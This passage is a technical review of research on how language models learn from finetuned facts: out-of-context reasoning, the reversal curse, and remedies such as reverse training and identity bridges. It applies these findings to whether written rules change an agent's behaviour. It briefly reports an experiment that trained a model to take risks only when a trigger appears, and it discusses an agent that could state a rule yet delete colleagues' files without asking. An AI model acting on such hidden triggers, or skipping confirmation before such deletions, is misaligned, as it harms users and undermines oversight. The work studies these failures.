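A model that answers "Princeton" has recalled a fact about Anya, but none of the biography experiments tested whether a fact changed a model's behavior. In the chatbot tests, a model must recall the facts from Pangolin's name alone before it can act on them, because the prompt contains that name and an unrelated question. Recall is not enough, since smaller models in those tests could describe a task without carrying it out.

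Models can build on only some of the facts they can recall, and which ones varies by model. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact "active" if it supports further learning and "inert" if the model can recall it but cannot build on it in a given task. To tell these apart, they took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They finetuned models on the labels for some places, including Paris, without mentioning continents. Then they asked for the labels of places that were not in the finetuning data, such as Munich. A model can get "crab" right for Munich only by using what it already knows about where Paris and Munich are.

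They ran this test on 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before finetuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, at the name of the place. Within each model, this measure correlated with later success at 0.87 to 0.92. Recall of the original relation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Controlling for the probe's results reduced these to between 0.40 and 0.58.

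The models' mistakes supported the same conclusion. If a model gave Munich the label "zebra", Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's three best guesses. The probe's best guesses included the wrong answer in 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers at random. The model's own best guesses included it in 11.5%.

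This extends the idea behind the biography probes to real models and real facts. But Mehri and Schütze did not vary how the pretraining text worded the facts, so the correlation they found cannot establish that rewording makes a fact active. They also had the models produce a label rather than change their behavior.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, intervened in the network instead. They finetuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked it what language people speak in John Doe's city. The new fact is the first step in reaching the answer, and the second is a fact the model had learned in pretraining, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In another set, the new fact was the second step. They finetuned the model on the fact that John Doe is the mayor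 of Tokyo and asked it to name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple.

Finetuning normally changes every layer of a network. Feng and colleagues kept it from changing either the first 24 layers or the last 8, and measured how high the model ranked the right answer among the candidates. The best possible rank is 0, and the model averaged about 9 before finetuning.

| Layers that finetuning could not change | Recall of the new fact | Use as first step | Use as second step |
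|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly in all three cases, but how it could use them depended on which layers stored them. A new fact stored in the early layers is available while the model processes John Doe's name, so later layers can use it to work out the language. A fact stored only in the late layers is available too late for that, but the model can still use it as the last step. Recall alone is therefore weak evidence that a fact is stored where the model can use it.

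A model can keep a fact in places other than the name. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which transplants selected parameters from a finetuned model into the original one, identifies two routes to a new fact. The model can add the information while it processes the name, or retrieve it at the last token before the answer. Sometimes either route is enough, and sometimes the model needs both. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes show that rewording makes facts available early, which is probably what matters when a description has to shape a whole reply.

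### How a model learns to use what it has stored

Storing a fact in the right layers helps only if other parts of the network can process it. Feng and colleagues suggest that these parts develop when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then learn the consequence by extracting the stored fact, whereas a model trained on the consequence before the fact has to memorize the consequence.

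To test this, they made up two relations, "dax" and "wug", and gave each city an animal. If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained models on such facts and their consequences in different orders, then taught them "dax" facts about new people and tested the "wug" consequences. Models that had seen the facts first, or facts and consequences mixed together, generalized far better than models that had seen all the consequences first, although all of them had learned the training material equally well. The effect also appeared in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Models that had seen the consequences first still generalized a little, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

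Feng and colleagues also tried to move the acquired skill from one model to another. They subtracted the parameters of a model trained only on the facts, W(F), from those of the same model after it had also learned the consequences, W(F, C). They then added the difference to a model trained on altered facts, F′, in which the people had other cities:

W(new) = W(F′) + W(F, C) − W(F).

The average rank of the animals that followed from the altered facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control that transplanted the effect of training on the consequences alone. If the difference contained only memorized consequences, the new model would have given the old animals. The old animals also moved up, to 3.30, so the difference contained some memorized answers along with the skill.

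If the same holds for chatbots, Oryx's French examples should teach a model most once it knows Oryx's description and can use that description to produce French replies. This would explain the combined benefit of rewordings and examples. However, Feng and colleagues tested consequences stated in words, not replies in a new language.

### Does a steering vector explain it?

A simpler mechanism comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that finetuning often has nearly the same effect as a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers v that one adds to a network's intermediate values:

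h → h + v.

In one task, Wang and colleagues finetuned Gemma 3 12B to choose the safe option in many different scenarios, without labeling any option as safe. Afterwards, the model could describe itself as cautious. They examined what the finetuned layer added to the network's computation at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly all lay along a single direction. "Cautious", "lowering" and "clarinet" were among the words closest to this direction.

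The same pattern appeared when the model learned the location of a city known only by a code name, or the rule behind an unnamed function. When the researchers trained vectors directly and changed nothing else in the model, the vectors worked at least as well as ordinary finetuning. The researchers suggest that the model already has a general representation of caution, or of London, that many of its abilities use. Finetuning moves the model toward this representation, so it also affects tasks that were not in the training data.

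Wang and colleagues cite the Pangolin experiment as the origin of this research, but none of their tasks trains a model on descriptions. In one task, the model made cautious choices and then had to say that it was cautious. In another, it saw a function's inputs and outputs and then had to state the rule. These tasks require a model to go from examples to a statement, while Pangolin requires it to go from a statement to behavior.

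Training on cautious choices directly rewards a vector that produces caution, but training on "Pangolin answers in German" rewards any vector that makes the word "German" more likely at that point, including a vector for German as a topic. That topic vector would change Pangolin's replies only if the model used the same representation for talking about German and for speaking it. Rewordings might favor such a shared representation, because one vector would have to work in many different sentences, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

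A single vector added everywhere could not explain the chatbots' behavior, since it would make all seven speak German. In the experiments with cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name. A vector that acts only at the word "Pangolin" would fit well with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that rewording makes facts readable from names.

One of their results suggests that such a vector may not link statements with behavior. They trained the model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Both the vectors and ordinary finetuning produced the right choices almost every time on new examples. But the model did worse on questions about the trigger than it had before training.

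## Why does it matter which half of a fact comes first?

Rewording a description can leave the two halves of a fact in the same order, and the model may then learn the fact in one direction only. Two members of the team behind the chatbot study noticed this during that work, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested it directly in *The Reversal Curse*. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. It matters for behavior because an instruction also has two halves, a situation and a response, and a model in use always receives the situation first.

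### Thirty invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of them, every training sentence gave the name before the description. For another 30, every sentence gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked about the facts in both directions, using prompts that were not in the training set. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

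| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because only exact matches counted, and a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, if the right name had become more likely but not the most likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one.

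Paraphrases had made a large difference to the chatbots, but here they did not help with reversed questions, because all of them kept the original order. One paraphrase calls Barrington "the acclaimed director of the virtual reality masterpiece", but her name still comes first. Training on such sentences lowers

− log p(director of "A Journey Through Time" | Daphne Barrington),

while the answer to the reversed question depends on

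p(Daphne Barrington | director of "A Journey Through Time").

None of these sentences gives the model practice at predicting her name from her description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, conclude that reversal requires this practice. More paraphrases in the same order did not help. Berglund and colleagues trained a small GPT-3 on 100 facts of each type, with 100 wordings each, and it got none of the reversed questions right.

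They also tried to teach the model that facts can appear in either order by adding 30 more celebrities to the training set, with each fact stated in both orders in separate documents. In the biography experiments, varied text about some people had made it easier for the model to recall facts about others. Here, seeing some facts in both orders did not help the model recall other facts in reverse.

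The failure does not depend on finetuning. Allen-Zhu and Li also found it in models that they trained from scratch on invented biographies. Given details such as Anya Briar Forger's birth date and birth city, the models almost never produced her name, even after training on such questions about other people. Berglund and colleagues also cite independent work that estimated how much each training text influences a prediction, in models of up to 52 billion parameters. For translation from English into Mandarin, texts with the English first had far more influence than texts with the Mandarin first.

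Order can even matter within a single answer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies that always named a person's employer before the city where they worked. A model could then answer "Which company and where did Anya work?" but failed when asked for the city first. Models could also give a full birth date but have trouble giving the year alone, which comes last in "October 2, 1996".

### Instructions that put the answer first

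The experiment closest to behavior is Experiment 3, in which Berglund and colleagues replaced facts about celebrities with instructions. They used 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They wrote each pair as an instruction in two ways and trained separate copies of the same model on the two versions:

| Version | Instruction in the training text | Correct answers in the test |
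|---|---|---|
| Question first | Answer "What was your favorite book as a child?" with "Charlotte's Web" | Above 80% |
| Answer first | Answer with "Charlotte's Web" when you see "What was your favorite book as a child?" | Below 7% |

For 1,000 of the pairs, the training set also contained a demonstration, with the question after "Q:" and the answer after "A:". The test used the other 100 pairs, which appeared in training only as instructions. The model received each question in the same format as the demonstrations, without the instruction, and had to give the exact answer. It had seen 1,000 instructions with matching demonstrations, so it only had to apply the same pattern to the other 100.

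The researchers trained Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters for 20 passes through the data, with five runs for each size. All three sizes succeeded when the question came first and failed when the answer came first.

Even the few correct answers in the answer-first version were probably luck. A model can guess better than by picking at random from the 1,100 answers, which would score far below 7%, because a question about books calls for a title. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the models gave related answers from training, which were sometimes correct. During training, the score fluctuated between 0% and 7% with no upward trend.

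Both versions contain the same information, and a person could follow either, but a model that predicts from left to right learns different things from them. The question-first version trains the model to make the answer more likely after the question. The answer-first version trains it to make the question more likely after "Charlotte's Web", which doesn't help it answer when a user asks that question.

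The question-first version succeeded at an easy task. The test repeats the question word for word, and in training only the word "with" separated that question from its answer. The model had to learn little more from the 1,000 demonstrations than that "A:" can replace "with". The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the wrong order can block even an easy step from instruction to behavior. It is only weak evidence that the right order makes a harder step possible, such as Pangolin's, where the description had to affect replies to questions that appeared nowhere in the training text.

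### How later models do

In the best-known result from 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. This gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for the child, it named the child for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Cruise as her son.

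They treated this result as tentative. They did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may have withheld some names because its developer had trained it to protect privacy. However, the Llama-1 base models had no such training and showed the same asymmetry.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 later models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Direct questions asked for the part of a fact that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and reverse questions asked for the part that comes first. To leave out facts that a model had never learned, the researchers counted only those the model could complete when given the start of the passage.

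GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. Rephrasing the questions had no significant effect on any model.

The 9-point gap is much smaller than the one in the celebrity experiment, but the two tests are not equivalent. The Wikipedia test sets a fact's direction from only one passage, but the same fact may appear on many other pages, some of which put its halves in the opposite order. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues had already suggested that large and varied training sets might hide the reversal curse in this way. Testing whether a newer model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order again requires invented facts.

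Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and the invented celebrities from 2023. They gave the model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, but the finetuned model was almost never right. It gave higher probabilities to names that had followed descriptions in training, regardless of which description it was given in the test. It had apparently learned which names can follow a description, but not which name belongs with which description.

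Reasoning before answering helps here too, though less than it did on the Wikipedia facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same kind of data and then trained it to write long chains of thought. The model still could not go straight from a description to a name, but it could propose a name, recall that person's description and check it against the one given. This brought its accuracy well above chance, though the checks were unreliable and it did far worse than a model with the facts in its prompt.

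### When the name is already in the prompt

Models have little trouble reversing a fact given in the prompt, but they have difficulty retrieving the fact from their parameters. Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about each celebrity in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for the other half. Even the smallest GPT-3 they tested, with 350 million parameters, got at least 96% right in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failures to word order rather than a lack of understanding of inverse relations.

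Including part of a fact in the prompt can be enough for a model to recall the rest. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) finetuned six chat models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, on the invented celebrities and tested them with open and multiple-choice questions. The models failed open questions in the reverse direction, as usual, but their results on four-option multiple-choice questions depended on which half of the fact had come first in training.

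After name-first training, the models answered between 65% and 78% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in both directions. Given the description of Daphne Barrington's work and four names, they could usually pick hers. After description-first training, they scored between 22% and 31%, which is about chance, even when the question had the same direction as the training text. Yet these same models scored 85% to 94% on a measure of word overlap when they had to supply the name themselves instead of choosing it from four options.

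To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models usually began that fact with a name, even when the question gave a description. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. With four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton. Starting from a name works only if the model has learned to recall descriptions from names, and description-first training does not teach this.

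Lin and colleagues call this habit a thinking bias. Training for 20 passes instead of 3 did not remove it. Adding multiple-choice examples about other celebrities improved only the answers about those celebrities. They found a similar pattern with invented books and their stories. They did not test the leading commercial models of the time.

This suggests that multiple-choice questions may not require reversal. With four names in the prompt, a model can recall each one's description in the trained direction and check which fits. That would explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash also failed with four names, since Lampinen and colleagues scored the names without showing them to the model as options. It could also explain why Calderon and colleagues' models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models know the association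 in both directions and have trouble only with recall, but checking each option in the trained direction would produce the same scores.

Related facts can also help. Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on articles about a large system of real-world categories and properties, renamed with invented words. With finetuning alone, the model did somewhat better than chance on reversed statements. In their example, a model has read "birds include eagles" and must judge whether eagles are a type of bird. If it has also read that eagles have wings, it can use that fact to link eagles to birds. The invented celebrities each had only a name and a description, so the model had no related facts to use.

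### Putting the situation first in a rule

Rules for AI systems often put the action first, as instructions for people do. Suppose that a company wants its agent, an AI that carries out tasks on a computer, to be careful with other people's files. It could write the rule in two ways:

- Ask the user for confirmation before deleting a file that someone else created.
- When a task involves deleting a file that someone else created, ask the user for confirmation.

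At work, the agent might receive a request to free up disk space and a list of files with their owners. This is the situation, and the agent has to produce the action. What matters is therefore

p(ask for confirmation | the task involves deleting someone else's file).

Training on the second wording raises this probability directly. Training on the first wording raises

p(deleting someone else's file | ask for confirmation),

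which helps the model finish a sentence about confirmation but does not lead it to ask for any. If every document about the rule names the action first, all of the training goes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the rule a thousand times would not help if each version kept that order.

This is an inference from Experiment 3, and no one appears to have tested it on specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Baines and colleagues do not list the order of situation and action among the conditions for their charter experiments. A test could train one model on each of two sets of documents that differ only in this order, then give both models the same later training and the same situations. Li and colleagues compare how models generalize after training on documents about different specifications, and their method could be adapted for this test.

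The effect is likely to be smaller than in Experiment 3. Asking before deleting someone's file is a sensible response that a model may already know from pretraining, whereas nothing about the question of a favorite childhood book requires the answer "Charlotte's Web". The rule about deleting files is also connected to much else that the model has learned, as the facts about birds are. An arbitrary rule, such as sending all refund requests above $340 to a particular office, is more at risk.

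An agent also often chooses from a short list of actions in its prompt, which makes its task more like a multiple-choice question. If it reasons before acting, it can consider each action and recall when the rules call for it, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash checked names against descriptions. This is easier with five actions than with hundreds of names. However, the agent has to think of checking, and the results with Gemini suggest that it will sometimes check badly. The experiments with celebrities don't show whether an action in such a list would work like a name or like a description.

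Longer documents may solve part of the problem by accident. Berglund and colleagues point out that ordinary writing often repeats a fact in the other order a sentence later. An article might state the rule about files with the action first, then describe an agent that came across a colleague's folder and stopped to ask. The problem is greatest when a program produces thousands of documents from one template, or when the documents only quote the rule in its original wording.

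A developer could reduce the risk with little effort by making sure that many documents give the situation before the action. Removing all action-first wording would leave the model less prepared to explain its rules, which it may also need to do. To answer "When do you ask for confirmation?", for example, the model has to recall the situation from the action, and action-first text prepares it to do that.

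A model trained only on action-first text could therefore list every case where it should ask for confirmation and still delete a colleague's files without asking.

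## Can the limit on direction be removed?

Researchers have found several ways to make a model recall a fact in the direction its training text left out. Most give the model practice in that direction, so they do little for facts the practice doesn't cover. This matters to a developer who can edit the training text but not change how the model learns from it.

### A memory that works one way

Ordinary training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the model never has to predict A from B. That alone does not explain the reversal curse, because a parameter change that improves one prediction might also improve the other. A small example shows how a change can improve only the first.

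Suppose that a model keeps its facts in a single matrix W and represents each name and description as a list of four numbers:

- Daphne Barrington: a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- Uriah Hawthorne: a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- The director of "A Journey Through Time": b₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- The composer of "Abyssal Melodies": b₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Training on the two facts with the name first stores each name as a key and each description as a value:

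W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ.

To look something up, the model multiplies W by the list for whatever it has just read. Each key then contributes its value in proportion to how well it matches the query. Barrington's name matches the first key and not the second:

W a₁ = b₁(a₁ · a₁) + b₂(a₂ · a₁) = b₁ × 1 + b₂ × 0 = b₁.

The description of her work matches neither key:

W b₁ = b₁(a₁ · b₁) + b₂(a₂ · b₁) = 0.

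The result is four zeros, so Barrington and Hawthorne are tied. A slight resemblance between the description and her name would not help, because this matrix can only return descriptions. The matrix still contains the fact, since its transpose Wᵀ would turn b₁ into a₁, but the model never computes with the transpose.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved that training can end in just such a tie. Their network has a single layer. It reads a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and gives every possible answer a score:

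scores = ½ W z(person) + ½ W z(relation),

where z is the list of numbers for each word. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns a network trained only on forward facts, such as that Alice's husband is Bob. For the question of who Bob's wife is, it states that

score(Alice) − score(any other wife) = 0.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the network always gives the two words equal weight, whereas a real one learns where to attend. It also assumes that each person has a separate coordinate, as in the example above, and that "wife" is the exact negative of "husband". Finally, it assumes that there are at least two couples, that W can take any form, and that the optimization problem describing where training ends has only one solution. Large models break several of these conditions. The theorem shows that forward facts and ordinary training are enough to produce the failure, but not that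 every model must fail.

### Statements that seem to say nothing

Ma and colleagues propose to remedy this by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but under the same assumptions the network then gives Alice the highest score when asked for Bob's wife.

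The reason lies in which solution training prefers. Many matrices fit the training data, and in this network gradient descent tends toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and a measure of its size. A simplified version with one couple, leaving out the relation words, gives the idea. Let the columns stand for reading Alice and reading Bob, and the rows for answering Alice and answering Bob:

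| | Read Alice | Read Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer Alice** | 1 | x |
| **Answer Bob** | 1 | 1 |

The forward fact requires the 1 at the bottom left, and the identity sentences require the other two. No training sentence sets x, the link from Bob back to Alice. The nuclear norm of this matrix is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|),

which is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. Adding the missing link makes the matrix smaller. With the forward fact alone, the smallest solution has zeros everywhere else, including at x.

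The method worked less well in a real model. Ma and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples. The model answered no reversed questions correctly when trained on forward facts alone, or when they added the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice". It improved only when they rewrote that sentence as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Repeating the forward facts then helped a great deal, and with six copies of each, the model named about half of the wives correctly.

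Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was close to 100% for single-token numbers used as names, but only 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on a training setting called weight decay. The model's main mistake was to repeat the name in the question, so that it gave Bob as the wife of Bob. It learned this shortcut within a few steps, long before it learned any reversals.

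### Training on text in reverse

A more direct approach is to train the model on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, as Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. For example, a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, also appears in a version that begins with her and ends "born was Cruise". Backward English is somewhat like a second language for the model, and what the model learns from it has to carry over to ordinary sentences.

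Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers divided the text before reversing it. They first tested this on artificial facts about entities with names made of several code words. Half of the facts appeared in both directions, and the test asked for the reverse of the other half. Models trained the standard way scored zero. Reversing the text word by word raised accuracy to 95.8% for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the model had learned the names backward too. Reversing the text but keeping each name intact gave 100% accuracy at every name length.

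They also used Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. A model with reverse training produced a person's full name 99% of the time when given all six facts about them, while a model with standard training never did. The reverse-trained model also never produced the name when given only the birth date. In the reversed biographies the name comes after all the facts, so the model can link it to the whole set. This is the same problem as with Anya Briar Forger's birth city.

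Reverse training doubles the text to process in pretraining. Golovneva and colleagues compared models with 1.4 billion parameters that had each processed two trillion tokens. One had trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and the others on one trillion tokens in both directions. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten tries to name the celebrity, the ordinary model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%. On a set of standard benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49.4% and that reverse-trained model 47.6%, about the same as a model trained on the same one trillion tokens in the forward direction only.

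### Training that looks both ways

Another option is to keep the text as it is and change what the model has to predict. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, used GLM, which can learn by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. If the blank covers Barrington's name, the model has to predict it from the description that follows.

Lv and colleagues finetuned GLM on sentences about the invented celebrities, always with the name first. When trained to fill in blanks, the 2-billion-parameter version answered 88% of reversed questions correctly, and the 10-billion-parameter version answered 74%. When trained on the same sentences to predict the next token, both scored zero. Since the models and sentences were the same, this is strong evidence that the prediction task matters. They then adapted Llama to learn by filling in blanks, using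 a method called BICO, and obtained a similar improvement.

The invented celebrities allow a rough comparison of the methods, although the scoring rules differed slightly. The table gives accuracy on reversed questions:

| Finetuning method | Model | Name first in training | Description first in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Golovneva and colleagues) | Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed text with names intact | Llama-2 7B | 89.7% | 6.0% |
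| Reversed text in random pieces of up to 25 tokens | Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 70.0% |
| Filling in blanks (Lv and colleagues) | Llama 7B | 68.3% | No significant gain |

The last column is the harder case, because the model has to produce a whole description from a name. Keeping only names intact can split a description, but a random piece of up to 25 tokens is often long enough to hold a whole one. Training on blanks made the right description more probable, but rarely probable enough for the model to write it.

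Masked diffusion models go further by not writing from left to right. They start with all blanks and fill them in over several rounds. Their training hides random tokens, and researchers have usually cited this to explain why they suffer less from the reversal curse. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this explanation is incomplete. Training on "____ is the director" teaches a model to predict a name that comes before the description, but a reversed question requires it to predict the name after the description.

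Their answer is that the two predictions share parameters. In a one-layer model, the description B adds this amount to the score of the name A at the blank:

α × Y(A, B).

Here Y(A, B) is the stored link from B to A, and α is the blank's attention weight on B. Position affects α but not Y, so strengthening the link in one arrangement also helps in the other. In terms of the earlier example, filling in the name adds the missing term a₁b₁ᵀ to the matrix.

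Jeon and colleagues tested this by changing only how the model represents positions. With learned absolute positions, which affect the stored link, accuracy on reversed sequences of ten tokens was 11.5%. With two kinds of relative positions, which affect only attention, it was 43.1% and 99.8%. All three models got at least 98% right in the original order, and a one-layer next-token model scored zero in reverse. In LLaDA, a much larger diffusion model, the correct answers to reversed questions became steadily more probable during training on forward facts, but remained less probable than the forward answers.

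*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist in these models, and that an edit adding a new fact in one direction may not work when the model is questioned in the other direction.

### Word order or the meaning of "father"?

A model might also fail at reversal because it doesn't understand that if A is B's father, B is A's son. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* separates this explanation from word order, using GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on invented families. For the test families, the models saw only sentences of the form "A is the father of B". Two questions then pull the explanations apart:

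- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but keeps A before B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training text, but puts B before A.

Under good training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind correctly and did far worse on the second. They showed the same gap for relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to understand. The gap nearly disappeared when the training text stated people's jobs in both orders. A diffusion model trained on the families also showed almost no gap.

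This is good evidence that a model can learn the inverse of a relation and still be unable to retrieve a fact backward, but it comes from small models and sentences built from templates, mostly with one training run per setting. The models also needed varied text to learn the inverse. They were tested on inverse statements about new people, with the forward fact given in the prompt. After training on 10,000 families with one paragraph per family, they correctly completed 13.5% of the statements. With ten differently worded paragraphs per family, they completed 95%.

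### One fact or two?

If a remedy led a model to store facts in a form it could use in either direction, practice with some facts might teach it to reverse others. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a form and found little sign of it. They studied two kinds of training with hidden words. BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million parameters, filled in the blanks directly, while Gemma-3 4B, a next-token model, read a sentence with blanks and then predicted the full sentence. For one simple dataset of artificial facts, they instead trained small models from scratch.

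Most facts in training appeared in both directions, and the test asked for the reverse of those that had appeared in only one. Standard next-token training still scored close to zero. Training with hidden words did much better, until Coda-Forno and colleagues made one change and never hid the first entity of a fact, such as the name in a sentence that starts with it:

| Dataset | Filling in blanks | Sentence with blanks, then full sentence | Either method, first entity never hidden |
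|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models therefore had to be trained to produce the name when it was hidden, because access to the words on both sides was not enough. In a related test, a model never trained to predict the second entity could not produce it even in the original order, although the entity had appeared in its input throughout training.

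The identity bridge is a partial exception. Ma and colleagues' model had to produce Alice's name only when the question already contained it, as in "Alice's husband", yet it learned half of the reversals. However, Alice was still an answer during training, and the method failed for most of the longer names.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the numbers inside the networks just before they answered a forward question and its reverse. They measured how different the two lists u and v were by the cosine distance:

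d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The two directions of a fact remained far apart. The researchers then subtracted one list from the other and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from those between two separate facts. In Gemma, the probe could not tell a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly confused the pair with two facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the networks seem to store each direction separately, with no general operation that turns one into the other.

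The experiments in which the first entity was never hidden are more convincing than this conclusion about storage. The distances come from only 20 facts in small models, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link between the two entries. We should also expect some distance anyway, because the network uses these numbers to produce an answer and the two questions have different answers.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) offers an explanation that fits separate entries, tracing the failure to how networks represent concepts. On this account, a network has no single, stable concept of Daphne Barrington that it uses both to read her name and to produce it, and its representations of different concepts become entangled. This is compatible with the explanation based on word order, which concerns what training rewards. It would also help explain why longer names are harder to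 reverse, since the network has to assemble its representation of the person from more pieces.

### What a developer can do with the data alone

A developer who has to work with an existing next-token model and can only choose its training text cannot use diffusion models or blank-filling. The best-supported option is to write out the facts in the missing direction. Lampinen and colleagues found an easy way to do this, which relies on models' ability to reverse facts in their prompt. With the whole set of invented celebrities in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the reversed questions almost perfectly.

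They therefore had a language model draw the inferences in advance and added them to the training text. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for whatever followed from it. The prompt included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" led to several new statements, including "zax are shorter than trillips". In another prompt, they supplied the full training set and asked for conclusions that combined one document with the rest. Finetuning on the enlarged set brought accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts to about the level reached with the full training set in the prompt.

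On their larger dataset of renamed animals and objects, the added inferences also helped with conclusions that required two facts, and even with simple rewordings. Categories remained difficult when the articles stated only one fact about them. They tested only one model, mostly on nonsense words, and did not give it the harder task of writing out its answers.

The added text doesn't seem to teach a model to reverse facts in general. Chaudhry and colleagues added inferences to one dataset and tested the model on a second, which it had learned without them. It did no better on the second than a model with ordinary finetuning. They also suspect that much of the improvement on pure reversals in the first dataset came from test questions appearing in the added text. Training the model to reason before it answers did carry over to the second dataset, though pure reversals remained difficult.

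For a company writing documents about its AI's conduct, rewriting only a sample of the rules is therefore unlikely to be enough. Each rule, even one that seems minor, needs text that gives the situation first and then the action. A language model with the rule in its prompt can write most of this text, but someone should check the results, because it is easy to reverse a rule's logic when only the order of its parts should change. For example, "When a task involves deleting a colleague's file, ask for confirmation" preserves the rule, but "When you ask for confirmation, the task involves deleting a colleague's file" is false, because an agent may need to ask about many other things.

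Which tokens count toward the training loss also matters. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that post-training often counts only the assistant's answer. If the rule about files appears only in user messages, the model may learn to respond to it there but not to recall it later. Training on documents in which every token counts avoids this problem.

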